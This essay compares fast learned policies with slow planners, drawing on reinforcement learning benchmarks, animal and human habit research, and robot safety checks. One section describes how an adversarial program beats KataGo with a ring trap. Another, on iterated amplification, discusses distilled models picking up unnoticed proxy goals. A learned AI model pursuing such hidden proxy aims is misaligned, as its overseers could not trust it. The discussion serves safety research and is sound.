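In *Beyond Policy Alignment*, Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (September 2026) argue that bringing the policy closer to the planner fixes only one part of the system. Their version, PL-MPC, makes three further changes. The critic learns from several consecutive real rewards before relying on its own estimate. The planner penalizes plans when several critics disagree about the value of the final state. The policy copies the planner's actions more closely when they came from an episode that went well.

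| HumanoidBench task | TD-MPC2 | Bootstrapped MPC | TD-M(PC)² | PL-MPC | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 196 | 358 | 852 | 658 | 700 |
| Slide | 210 | 498 | 902 | 910 | 700 |
| Hurdle | 86 | 165 | 199 | 466 | 700 |
| Balance (hard) | 102 | 104 | 98 | 387 | 800 |

The gains on the last two tasks are large, but PL-MPC's results varied widely between training runs, and it did worse than its predecessor at running. Penalizing critic uncertainty can also hurt performance. When Spieler and Behnke added a similar penalty to TD-MPC2 without retraining it, the score on a reaching task fell from 5,037 to 399.

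Learned values have also entered the planning cost in a paper LeCun co-wrote. In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) trained a network to encode states so that the distance between two of them reflects how many steps it takes to get from one to the other. The planner minimises that distance to the goal. On one version of the two-room task, the success rate rose from 55% with a standard JEPA to 71%. This agent has no fast policy, but the behaviour of whatever collected the data can still affect its planning. Destrade and colleagues point out that if the recorded paths wander, neighbouring states can look far apart.

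### How far more search repairs a flawed network

If the trained networks mislead the planner, an obvious response is to search more. The best measurements of how well this works come from Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, trains much like AlphaZero, and 64 simulations (or "visits") per move are enough for superhuman play.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

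The attacker won every game when KataGo played without search and 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It won 82% at 1 million visits and 72% at 10 million, though each figure comes from only 50 games. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. Increasing KataGo's search roughly 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to 10 million visits, thus lowered the attacker's win rate by about 25 percentage points.

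KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained it further and it began to win again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two other defences: nine alternating rounds of training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, and a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's. The table combines both papers' results with a figure from the research institute FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board* (2024) for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits.

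| Program attacked | Attacker's win rate, by the program's visits per move |
|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 97.3% (4,096), 82% (1 million), 72% (10 million) |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 47% (4,096), 17.5% (100,000) |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024, more again | 56% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds, final attacker | 42% (65,536) |
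| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | 78% (65,536) |

The rows involve different attackers, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Within each row, more search always helped KataGo, and in one case it almost eliminated the losses. In the other cases, KataGo kept losing to an attacker that any club player could beat.

Search can override a wrong estimate when the simulated games run far enough to reach the capture, because the rules then determine the result. Until then, the search scores positions with a value network that rates the ring as safe, and it chooses which positions to visit partly by the priors of a policy trained the same way. The experiments don't show how much each network contributes to the error.

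An attacker that searches for weaknesses will find more of them than ordinary opponents do, so these rates are weak evidence of how often KataGo fails in normal play. They also reflect only failures of skill, because KataGo only ever pursued its objective of winning, which the rules of Go define perfectly. A correct objective and an enormous amount of planning could not make up for a gap in what the networks had learned.

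### A policy that helps to train itself

In expert iteration, the policy guides the planner that trains it. Whether this loop improves the policy can depend on the search budget, as the sacrifice example shows. With 800 simulations, the sacrifice gets 378 visits, so its training target is 47%, up from the policy's prior of 1%. After some training, the search will examine the sacrifice almost immediately. With 400 simulations, it gets no visits, so its target is 0%. Training then pushes its prior below 1%, and the next search is even less likely to find it.

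*Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) notes that AlphaZero's search doesn't guarantee a better policy when the budget is small. It uses Gumbel AlphaZero, a variant that does offer a guarantee. As *MiniZero* (2023) explains, this variant adds random numbers to the policy's scores, takes the top few moves as candidates and divides the simulations among them, dropping the weaker ones as it goes. The training target comes from estimated values instead of visit counts. For moves the search didn't try, the value network fills in an estimate, so the policy no longer learns that an unexamined move is a bad one. The loop therefore relies more on the value network. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that search in ordinary AlphaZero improves the policy as long as the value estimates are accurate enough.

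KataGo's ring problem probably persisted through years of this loop because both sides in self-play had the same weakness, so their games seldom produced the positions that would have exposed it. Tseng and colleagues ruled out the type of network as the cause and suspect self-play.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a similar loop, called iterated distillation and amplification, for training AI systems to do what people want. In the amplification step, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, has many copies of a fast model answer those, and combines the answers. This is slow but gives better answers than the model could give alone. In the distillation step, engineers train a new fast model to produce the combined answers directly. The person then repeats the cycle with copies of the new model.

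In a 2017 essay, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano compared this with AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero. In AlphaGo Zero, the policy's move probabilities are the fast model, and tree search is the amplification. Such a loop attracted him because it needs a way to make a model more capable without spoiling its aims, instead of a reward function that captures everything people care about, which nobody knows how to write. He added that tree search towards a simple goal in the real world would not meet this requirement, but letting a well-meaning model think for longer might.

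According to Ajeya Cotra's 2018 summary on Christiano's blog, the scheme works only if amplification and distillation both preserve alignment. For distillation, this means the fast model must behave as the slow system would have, without acquiring aims of its own or losing something the person values. This is demanding because the fast model could learn proxy goals. Small risks also add up over repeated rounds. If each round had an independent 1% chance of introducing a bad aim that nobody noticed, the chance of at least one after 20 rounds would be about 18%. The flawed model would then help answer the questions from which its successor learns.

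LeCun's design has the advantage that the same intrinsic cost scores the planner's predictions in every round, however the policy has changed. Christiano's scheme relies on the person and the model to score them. But how much LeCun's approach helps depends on how good the intrinsic cost is, and Christiano hoped to avoid the problem of writing a good one.

### When the loop corrects errors

Suppose the delivery robot's policy has learned always to go right, and the robot now works in a building where people use both corridors. A planner that considers both corridors will choose the left one whenever someone is standing in the right one, and the policy learns this exception by training on those choices. If the planner only adjusts the policy's drafts, every plan goes right. The policy then trains on the best of those plans and keeps its rule, which the planner's output appears to support.

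The critic's overestimates are more likely to be corrected than its underestimates. If it overrates a newly opened corridor, the planner will usually send the robot there, and the actual result corrects the estimate. The robot stays away from a corridor the critic underrates, so that error goes undetected. The overestimates in TD-MPC2 are an exception. The critic overrated the policy's actions, but the planner kept finding better ones, so those estimates went untested.

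The loop also makes some failures harder to diagnose. Running the planner from the state where a policy failed can show whether the policy is at fault, but only if the planner doesn't start from the policy's draft. Otherwise the two may agree because they share the same mistake. Planning without the drafts works well enough on a task with one control, but on Humanoid Run, Spieler and Behnke's planner scored 7 without them.

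## What habits in animals and people show

Psychologists were studying how a fast system learns alongside a slow one long before engineers distilled planners into networks. Much of their evidence suggests that animals choose actions in two ways. Goal-directed choices depend on what an action will lead to, while habitual ones are direct responses to the situation. LeCun draws on the human version of this idea when he compares his two modes with Kahneman's two systems. To find out why a rat presses a lever, experimenters change how much the result is worth to the rat and see whether its behaviour changes too.

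### The devaluation experiment

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) describes two experiments that followed roughly these steps.

1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for one kind of food. They also get a second kind, which comes whether or not they press.
2. The experimenters make one group of rats averse to the food they worked for, by pairing it with illness. They make a control group averse to the free food instead.
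3. The rats get another chance to press the lever, which now delivers nothing.
4. The experimenters compare how often the two groups press.

The third step withholds the food because a rat that got it could taste it, dislike it and learn from that to stop pressing. To press less without the food, the rat has to combine two facts it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food now repels it. The control group rules out the possibility that illness makes rats press less in general.

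In both experiments, the rats pressed less than the control group if they had an aversion to the food they had worked for. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats' pressing therefore depended on what the food was worth to them.

In 1982 Adams reported that the length of training affects whether rats keep pressing a lever for sugar after the sugar has become associated with illness. According to *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (Gershman, Markman and Otto, 2014), moderately trained rats stopped pressing, but rats with much longer training continued. Psychologists call this continued pressing a habit.

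The rats disliked illness as much after the experiment as before it, but their expectation of what the food would do to them changed. In LeCun's terms, the critic had learned something new while the intrinsic cost stayed fixed. So a habit can go out of date even when the underlying objective never changes.

### Handing control to the more certain system

In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan tried to explain why an animal would have both a goal-directed system and a habit system, and when each would take over, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. They modelled goal-directed choice as a tree search and habit as a table of cached values. Each cached value, Q(s,a), estimates how much reward will eventually follow action a in state s. It doesn't record what the reward was, so making the rat averse to sugar doesn't change the cached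 value of pressing the lever.

The two systems make errors for different reasons. A tree search learns a lot from each experience, but every step of the search adds computational noise. Looking up a cached value adds very little noise, but the values are slow to learn because information about a reward passes back gradually through a sequence of actions. In the model, each system estimates the variance of its answer, and the rat uses the answer with the lower variance.

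Suppose that, after long training, the tree search has a variance of 0.005 from limited experience, plus 0.005 for each step it looks ahead. Pressing the lever is two steps from the food, and entering the food tray is one step from it. The figures in the table are invented, but their pattern matches the simulations.

| Action | Variance, tree search | Variance, cached value | System in control |
|---|---|---|---|
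| Lever press, early in training | 0.030 | 0.040 | Tree search |
| Lever press, after long training | 0.015 | 0.012 | Cached value |
| Entering the food tray, after long training | 0.010 | 0.012 | Tree search |
| Lever press, after long training with two actions and two foods | 0.018 | 0.020 | Tree search |

Real rats show much the same pattern. When two actions earn two different foods, the rats remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Visits to the food tray seem to remain sensitive too, although in the experiment Daw and colleagues cite, the effect was significant only when the experimenters pooled several groups.

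Brain damage can also change which system controls behavior. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, stay goal-directed no matter how long they train. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes rats insensitive to devaluation even after moderate training.

Daw and colleagues write that "both controllers are pursuing identical rational ends". On their account, a habit approximates the goal-directed system's answer with less computation and has no aim of its own. But choosing between the controllers by variance does little to protect a rat from an outdated habit. The variance of a cached value depends on how much the rat has experienced and how often values tend to change. It doesn't rise when the rat falls ill somewhere else, so the rat can remain confident in a value that is now wrong. Daw and colleagues suggest that eating the devalued food can return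 control to the tree search by reducing the search's uncertainty about the food's value.

### Habits without values

A cached value records how much reward an action has brought, but in 2019 Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed that habits can form without any such record. The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) reports that they tested the idea in a computer simulation rather than on living animals. Shenhav told the newspaper that "repeating an action will lead you to do that more". In a separate chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that William James held a similar view of habit in 1890.

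For an action that leads straight to a reward, the two theories correspond to two simple learning rules:

- cached value: Q ← Q + α(r − Q)
- repetition: H ← H + α(x − H)

r is the reward that followed the action, and α sets the speed of learning. H is the strength of the habit, and x is 1 if the animal took the action in that situation and 0 otherwise. Suppose α is 0.1 and long training has brought both Q and H close to 1. If the rat then presses ten times without reward, Q falls to about 0.35. H stays close to 1 because the rat pressed each time. H falls only if something else, such as the goal-directed system, gets the rat to do something different.

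A devaluation test can't distinguish these theories. Neither rule includes the identity of the food, so illness away from the lever changes neither number. The theories make different predictions when the animal keeps acting and the rewards change, as in the ten unrewarded presses.

The repetition rule is very similar to distillation. When engineers train a policy with the loss −log π(a|s), as Anthony and colleagues did with their simpler Hex apprentice, each update raises the network's score for the planner's action in proportion to 1 − π(a|s), the gap between what the planner did and how strongly the network predicted it. The repetition rule updates H using the same gap, with the animal's own action in place of the planner's.

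### A dopamine signal for actions

Until recently there was little direct evidence that brains compute this gap. Dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, is best known for conveying reward prediction errors, the differences between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found a different dopamine signal in a region of the mouse brain called the tail of the striatum.

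The mice poked their noses into a central port, heard a burst of tones, and had to go left or right for water depending on whether the tones were mostly high or low. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site. The rise shrank as the mice learned which way to go for each sound, and grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, which made the movement harder to predict. An unexpectedly large or small reward had no significant effect.

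The researchers tested whether the signal drives learning by using light to trigger extra dopamine when the mice chose a particular side. Over a session, the mice became more likely to choose that side. The light didn't affect the choice in progress, so it probably changed what the mice learned rather than pushing them to one side. Extra dopamine at the outcome didn't bias later choices.

Greenstreet and colleagues also built a model with two controllers, one that learns from rewards and a second that learns only from action prediction errors. The second can't learn the task alone, because a mouse that starts by choosing at random would learn to keep choosing at random. Once the reward-based controller starts to favour the right answers, the second learns to make the same choices, and the two together learn faster than the reward-based controller does alone.

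In mice, switching off cells in the tail of the striatum made little difference early in training. The effect became consistent once the mice chose correctly more than about 65% of the time, and was largest in experts. This is good evidence that control moves to a system that learned by repeating another system's choices. The researchers write that this value-free system "learns to mimic and store" those choices.

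The student in the model closely resembles a distilled policy in some ways. Both learn from actions without receiving the actions' values, and both can end up doing the task alone. But the student's teacher is a controller trained on rewards, with no planner or world model. The student also learns from whatever the mouse does, including the student's own choices once it has taken over. A distilled policy has this problem only where the planner merely adjusts actions the policy proposes.

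Greenstreet and colleagues cite earlier work in which such associations, stored in the corresponding region of the primate brain, lasted more than 100 days without reinforcement. They see this as useful, because an action that has worked for months is worth keeping through a few bad days.

Some questions about the signal remain open. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the same region responds to threats, and the researchers saw this in their own mice. They suggest that separate groups of cells may carry the two signals. The evidence linking the signal to devaluation comes mainly from computer models, in which associations learned this way persist after an outcome loses its value.

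### Five failures with people

The effect of long training has been much harder to show in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009 in an experiment with 31 people who pressed keys for snacks. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five failed attempts to produce habits through extra training.

In one experiment, students had either 6 or 99 training trials in pressing foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come on that side. Extra training didn't make them more likely to press the pedal for the disconnected wrist. A version with loud noises gave the same result, as did a task in which people worked for rewards.

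The last two experiments repeated Tricomi's. In the second, people pressed keys for M&Ms and popcorn, then ate as much as they wanted of one snack. One group trained for a single day and made about 2,100 presses on average, while the other trained for three days and made about 11,400. Afterwards, the one-day group made 1.1 fewer presses a second for the snack they had just filled up on, and the three-day group made 1.65 fewer. If anything, the group with more training cut back more, but the groups' sensitivity to devaluation didn't differ significantly.

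People in the three-day group were more likely to say they had pressed without having to remember to, but their behaviour was still flexible. In a final speeded test, participants in both groups responded to the picture for the snack they still wanted about 22 times out of 27, and to the other picture fewer than 3 times.

De Wit and colleagues suggest several explanations. Three days may be too short, since one diary study found that people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit. Alternatively, healthy adults may form habits quickly but override them when they notice the outcome has changed. Tricomi's participants were lying in a noisy brain scanner, which might have made overriding harder.

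This second explanation reveals a weakness in the test. Someone who keeps pressing for an unwanted snack might have a strong habit or a weak goal-directed system, and we can't tell which from the number of presses. The same ambiguity affects studies that found less sensitivity to devaluation in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. De Wit and colleagues think poor goal-directed control fits those results better than unusually strong habits.

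Some evidence from everyday life suggests that habits can ignore an outcome's value. In a field experiment, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but their habit didn't predict how much they ate in a meeting room. The familiar setting seems to have triggered the eating.

More recent experiments have been more successful. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone game in which longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. The most engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they had practiced more and received more rewards. If repetition alone determined habit strength, they should have been the most habitual.

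*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responses after a single session of about an hour. The researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one version of the task and 30% in another, and they haven't yet checked whether it predicts people's habits outside the laboratory. The review *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* nevertheless argues that evidence from several fields shows habits working independently of goals. Repetition probably builds habits in people, but it's still unclear how much repetition is needed and how often people act on habits against their current goals.

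### How rest and replay can update a habit

A fast system can sometimes adjust without new experience. Gershman and colleagues tested a design called DYNA, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton introduced in 1990. In DYNA, the fast system makes every choice, and a model of the world trains it in spare moments by replaying old situations and predicting what would follow. Dreamer trains its policy in a similar way.

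The experiment had four phases.

1. People learned that button A led to a green screen and button B to a blue one.
2. They chose between A, which paid 2 cents, and B, which paid 1 cent. Nearly everyone came to prefer A.
3. They made choices on the green and blue screens, without going through the first screen. Green paid up to 2 cents and blue up to 25.
4. They chose between A and B again, without seeing what they earned. Only the first choice counted, so A was still worth 2 cents and B was worth 1.

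A perfect planner would have picked A in the last phase. So would a fast system with no help from a model, because its values for A and B had not changed. But a fast system trained by replay would have learned in the third phase that B leads to the blue screen and its 25 cents, and might then choose B even where the blue screen no longer paid.

Many people did this. Choices of B rose from 12% in the second phase to 56% in the last. The rise was smaller, from 11% to 41%, among people who had to count tones during the third phase, which presumably left them less capacity for replay. In another experiment, everyone counted tones, but some then rested for three minutes and listened to piano music. Those who rested chose B 54% of the time, compared with 40% for those who didn't.

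People may have misunderstood the last phase and planned two steps ahead. Gershman and colleagues can't exclude this, but they give reasons to doubt it. Counting tones in the last phase should have disrupted planning, but it made no detectable difference. In one version, the instructions stated plainly that later choices wouldn't affect the reward, but people still chose B almost half the time.

If the DYNA explanation is right, training from a model gave the fast system information about the second screen without any new experience of the first. But the system stored only the resulting preference for B, so it couldn't adjust when the second screen no longer counted. A distilled policy trained from a planner that looks far ahead could make the same mistake if the objective later covered a shorter period.

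Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, looked for replay directly in brain activity. They scanned the brains of 24 people playing a game in which they searched buildings for money. The first stage showed a face and the second a scene, or the reverse, so a classifier could detect when brain activity during rest resembled the first stage. The researchers then changed the rewards at the second stage only.

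People whose brains showed more replay of the first stage during rest were more likely to change their first choice afterwards (a correlation of 0.54). In games where the rewards stayed the same, the correlation was −0.13. Replay was also strongest in the first rest after the rewards changed, when the new rewards were most surprising. A correlation across 24 people can't show that replay caused them to change their choice, though it fits the experiment with the piano piece.

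Results from other methods mostly agree with this. In *The roles of online and offline replay in planning*, people who rested after a change in rewards replayed the moves they went on to choose. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* found signs of a similar update in people's ratings of the options but not in their choices. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* notes that enough replay can match planning after a change in rewards, but replay alone falls short when time is limited or the situation is truly new. The fast system acts on its old values until the replay is finished.

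### Moral aversions as cached responses

Habits of this kind may also affect moral judgment. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Most people think pushing him would be wrong, yet most accept pulling a switch that diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person. A planner that counted only deaths would treat the two cases alike.

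In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed that the difference comes partly from cached values. Pushing people has led to tears, anger and punishment since childhood, so the action itself has acquired a negative value, while pulling a switch has no such history. *Models of morality* similarly contrasts pushing a door, which has usually turned out well, with pushing a person, which hasn't.

Some of Cushman's evidence comes from a study in which he and his colleagues had volunteers perform pretend acts of violence, such as firing a fake gun at an experimenter. The volunteers knew nobody would be hurt, but they had a stronger physical stress response than people who only watched. This is much like a devaluation test, because the aversion to the action remained even though the bad outcome was gone.

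*Models of morality* also describes another possible explanation, a Pavlovian system that produces automatic withdrawal from unpleasant things. Someone might recoil from a gun pointed at a face without having learned anything about the action of firing. The weaker response in people who watched counts against this somewhat, though they were also less involved in the scene.

Cushman's account also has to explain where the cached value comes from, since almost nobody has been punished for pushing a man off a bridge. The value would have to generalise from shoving in the playground, or come from stories and other people's reactions. People might also have considered reasons for treating the two cases differently, such as that pushing uses the man as a means of stopping the trolley. A judgment that depends on the purpose of the harm seems to need more than a stored reaction to a type of movement.

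If Cushman is even partly right, a cached response is sometimes worth keeping. Someone with a persuasive but mistaken plan to do good by hurting somebody may still be too reluctant to carry it out. Millidge's case for amortized systems relies on a similar steadiness, although it would also make such a policy just as hard to change for the better.

### Rats, people and distilled policies

The devaluation test also works well on machines, as the corridor example showed, and the rat experiments suggest two checks. Changing the cost of an unrelated outcome shows whether the policy reacts to any change at all, and running the planner shows whether the new cost is large enough to matter. An engineer can switch off the planner or the policy completely, whereas neuroscientists have to use lesions and drugs that may have other effects.

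The effect of long training carries over less well. In rats, more training seems to shift control from one system to another, but a Mode-1 policy doesn't respond to the current cost even after brief training, unless the cost is one of its inputs. De Wit's failures to produce habits in people therefore shouldn't reassure us about such a policy. Her participants probably stayed flexible because their goal-directed systems were still running and could override a habit, while an agent acting purely in Mode-1 has no other system running that could override its policy.

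Animal habits are also weak evidence that a distilled policy would acquire values. An overtrained rat repeats a movement, and if its visits to the food tray still drop when the food is devalued, it is pressing the lever without much interest in the food. That looks more like a reflex than a learned value. For the rat, the equivalent of the cart and the side door would be a blocked lever and another way to get food it no longer wanted.

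## Ways to keep the fast policy tied to the objective

Engineers can build in ways to override a Mode-1 agent's policy, by having the world model score the policy's proposals, keeping a safe plan in reserve, or handing control to the planner when a situation looks unfamiliar. They can also test the policy before use, give it the objective as an input, or distill it again when something changes.

### Scoring proposals before acting

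WARP-JEPA's networks propose plans, and its world model and cost choose between them. Engineers can add the same arrangement to a finished policy. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes GPC, which leaves a robot policy's weights unchanged. It predicts the results of several proposals, then ranks and refines them before the robot moves. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes WAC, a similar system for language agents, which sends the policy's proposals back with reasons if none looks good enough.

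Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), who work at a robotics company, combined this kind of scoring with fixed rules in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*. One decision goes as follows.

1. A robot policy, a planner and a library of standard movements propose up to 16 short action sequences.
2. A JEPA world model predicts up to two seconds ahead for each sequence. Trained networks estimate the progress it would make and the risk of a collision, a stall or a failure.
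3. A weighted sum of these estimates ranks the sequences.
4. Eight fixed checks, together called a shield, remove any sequence that would break a limit on speed, joint position, clearance and so on. One check requires that the robot could still brake safely afterwards.
5. The robot carries out the start of the best remaining sequence. If none remains, it stops, backs up, searches again or calls a person, in that order.

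The shield has no trained weights, so retraining can't change it. The same is true of LeCun's guardrail terms, but those are added to other costs, while the shield is a veto. In the kitchen example, passing the child brought the direct route's total cost to 9. If the detour had taken ten steps at a cost of 1 each, the planner would have carried the hot pan past the child. A veto would have ruled out the direct route however long the detour was.

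Zhong and colleagues ran 600 simulated episodes with each version.

| Version | Success | Collisions | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's first proposal, no checks | 54% | 18% | 0% |
| With a simple one-step collision check | 53% | 11% | 6% |
| With the full shield | 55% | 4% | 11% |
| With world-model ranking only | 59% | 9% | 0% |
| With ranking and the full shield | 62% | 3% | 8% |
| Best proposal, chosen with hindsight | 74% | 1% | 8% |

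Most of the fall in collisions came from the shield. Adding ranking to the shield raised the success rate by 7 points, a statistically significant gain, but the 3-point gain from adding the shield to ranking could be due to chance. A full decision took 590 milliseconds on the robot's own computer, of which the shield took only 14. The robot therefore runs the ranking in the background, and if a ranking arrives late, it acts using only the policy's proposal and the shield. The learned collision estimate missed 14% of collisions. Zhong and colleagues list other hazards the shield would miss: a transparent obstacle, a load that lengthens the braking distance, and a person who steps into the path after the check.

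A check of this kind can only choose from the proposals it receives. If each of 16 independent proposals has a 5% chance of being good, there is a 56% chance that at least one is good. If each has a 0.1% chance, that falls to 1.6%. If a corridor policy always goes right, all 16 of its proposals will go right, and when someone is standing there, a shield can at most stop the robot.

In *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of proposal affects the outcome. They took a strong robot policy, generated eight proposals in each of 263 simulated situations, and tried each proposal twice from the same starting point. In 82% of the situations, all 16 attempts had the same outcome. A trained value network meant to pick the best proposal did 1.66 percentage points worse than choosing at random. Even choosing with hindsight gained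 only about 1.4 points, which could be chance. These results come from one policy on one benchmark, and the proposals in Zhong's experiment must have varied much more, since choosing among them at random succeeded only 31% of the time. Before relying on a scorer, engineers should check whether the proposals lead to different outcomes.

### Keeping a safe plan in reserve

Control engineers have a check that needs less computation and comes with a proof. In *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023) trained a network to imitate a planner's whole sequence of actions instead of only the next one. The controller starts with one safe plan, then repeats four steps.

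1. The network proposes a new plan from the current state.
2. The controller simulates the plan once. The plan has to stay within every limit and end in a region where a simple backup controller is safe.
3. If the plan passes, the controller compares its cost with that of the reserve plan and adopts the cheaper one. If the plan fails, the controller keeps the reserve.
4. The controller carries out the first action of the adopted plan. The rest of that plan, with one backup action added at the end, becomes the new reserve.

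The reserve is always safe because it is the unused part of a plan that has already passed the check, followed by a controller that is safe where that plan ends.

In simulation, the unchecked network stayed within the limits in 99.9% of runs with a chemical reactor but only 84.8% with a quadcopter near a wall. With the check, both figures were 100%. The controller used the reserve plan 48.8% of the time for the reactor and 8.16% for the quadcopter. Nearly all the reactor's rejected plans failed the check because they scored worse on the objective than the reserve plan, so a high fallback rate doesn't necessarily indicate danger.

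The quadcopter's network took 0.065 milliseconds per decision and the check took another 0.146 milliseconds, so checking roughly tripled the time. A conventional solver took about 1.6 seconds.

This method ties a policy to the objective unusually closely. Whatever the network has learned to favour, its plan takes effect only if it is safe and scores at least as well on the objective as the reserve plan. A proxy goal could still have some influence if it led the network to propose a plan that beats the reserve but falls well short of the best one. The larger weakness is that the proof assumes a perfect model of the system and fixed limits. Hose and colleagues leave handling model errors to future work. The limits can also change. For example, if a child walks into the kitchen, a plan that was safe a moment ago may not be safe now.

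The choice of fallback also affects safety and task performance. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares four fallbacks. Retreating cut the hazard rate from 0.269 to about 0.07. Holding still reduced task performance the most, and the two fallbacks that changed the policy's command as little as possible left significantly more hazards than retreating did. Some systems intervene only after they detect a problem. *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (2025) reports a test on a physical robot in which a provably stable controller took over from the network steering the wheels after about 80 seconds, when the tracking error passed a set bound. Intervening after an error is acceptable when a robot has drifted off a painted line, but it is too late when the robot has already dropped the pan.

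### Testing the policy before use

All the checking can also be done in advance. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, designed a planner that stays within its limits even if every action is wrong by up to a set amount, η. Any network whose actions stay within η of the planner's has the same guarantee.

To estimate how often their network did so, they ran it from 34,980 random starting states of a simulated reactor. It stayed within η for the whole of 99.87% of the runs. A standard statistical result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the margin of error for p runs as

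√(ln(2/δ) / (2p))

where δ is the chance of being wrong that the engineers will accept. For δ = 0.01 the margin is about 0.0087, so they could be 99% confident that the true rate was at least 99%. The network took 3 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.71 seconds for the planner. Building and testing it took about 500 hours on a four-core PC.

The result holds only for starting states like those in the test and for a reactor that behaves like the simulated one. It also gives no guarantee for up to one run in a hundred. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) reports a success rate of 97.99% over 35,000 test runs for a power tool's controller. The same formula gives a lower bound of 97.1% for that rate.

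Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) replaced the sampling with a proof in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*. Between training points, the network and the planner can move apart only as fast as their outputs can change:

gap ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × d + e

The gap between the planner's output and the network's is at most (L₁ + L₂)d + e. Here L₁ and L₂ are the most that the planner's and the network's outputs can change per unit of distance, d is the distance to the nearest training point, and e is the largest error on the training points. For a simulated reactor with four state variables, the target was a gap of at most 0.05, a tenth of the range of possible actions. With L₁ = 3.15, L₂ = 3.5 and e = 0.01, every state had to lie within 0.006 of a training point, which required 6.4 million points. The finished network took 0.59 milliseconds per decision,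 compared with 20.73 for the planner, with no check while running.

A network this close to its planner can do little to pursue a proxy goal, at least in the states the proof covers. But the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and at the same spacing, a fifth variable with a similar range could multiply it by about 67. Alsmeier and colleagues also estimated L₁ from 10,000 samples, so the proof is only as reliable as that estimate. A planner that switches abruptly between passing a pillar on the left and on the right would be hard to certify at all, because a network whose output can change only gradually can't reproduce the jump.

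### Returning to the planner in unfamiliar situations

A policy is least reliable in situations unlike its training, so an agent could use the policy in familiar situations and plan in the rest. In *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026), a fast policy pauses for a slower planner whenever its uncertainty exceeds 0.1. Its average uncertainty on a validation set was about 0.09, so the threshold leaves little room for ordinary variation. *When to Plan* (2026) describes a system that learns when to switch but assumes a perfect world model. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) uses a learned model, and planning supplied more than 60% of the actions.

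Frequent switching to a slow solver soon uses up the time the policy saved. If the quadcopter had called the 1.6-second solver whenever it fell back, on about 8% of decisions, its average decision would have taken about 130 milliseconds instead of 0.2. Replaying a reserve plan avoids this delay.

This method depends on how well a detector recognizes unfamiliar cases. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random unfamiliar case than to a random familiar one. Random guessing gets 0.5. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares eight detectors on a simulated moon landing with nine kinds of disturbance, such as noisy sensors and a stuck actuator. Their average scores ranged from 0.495 to 0.874. The best detector for one task may be mediocre for another. On a related measure where 1 is perfect, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution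 Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one detector scored 0.913 on the moon landing but 0.706 on Acrobot.

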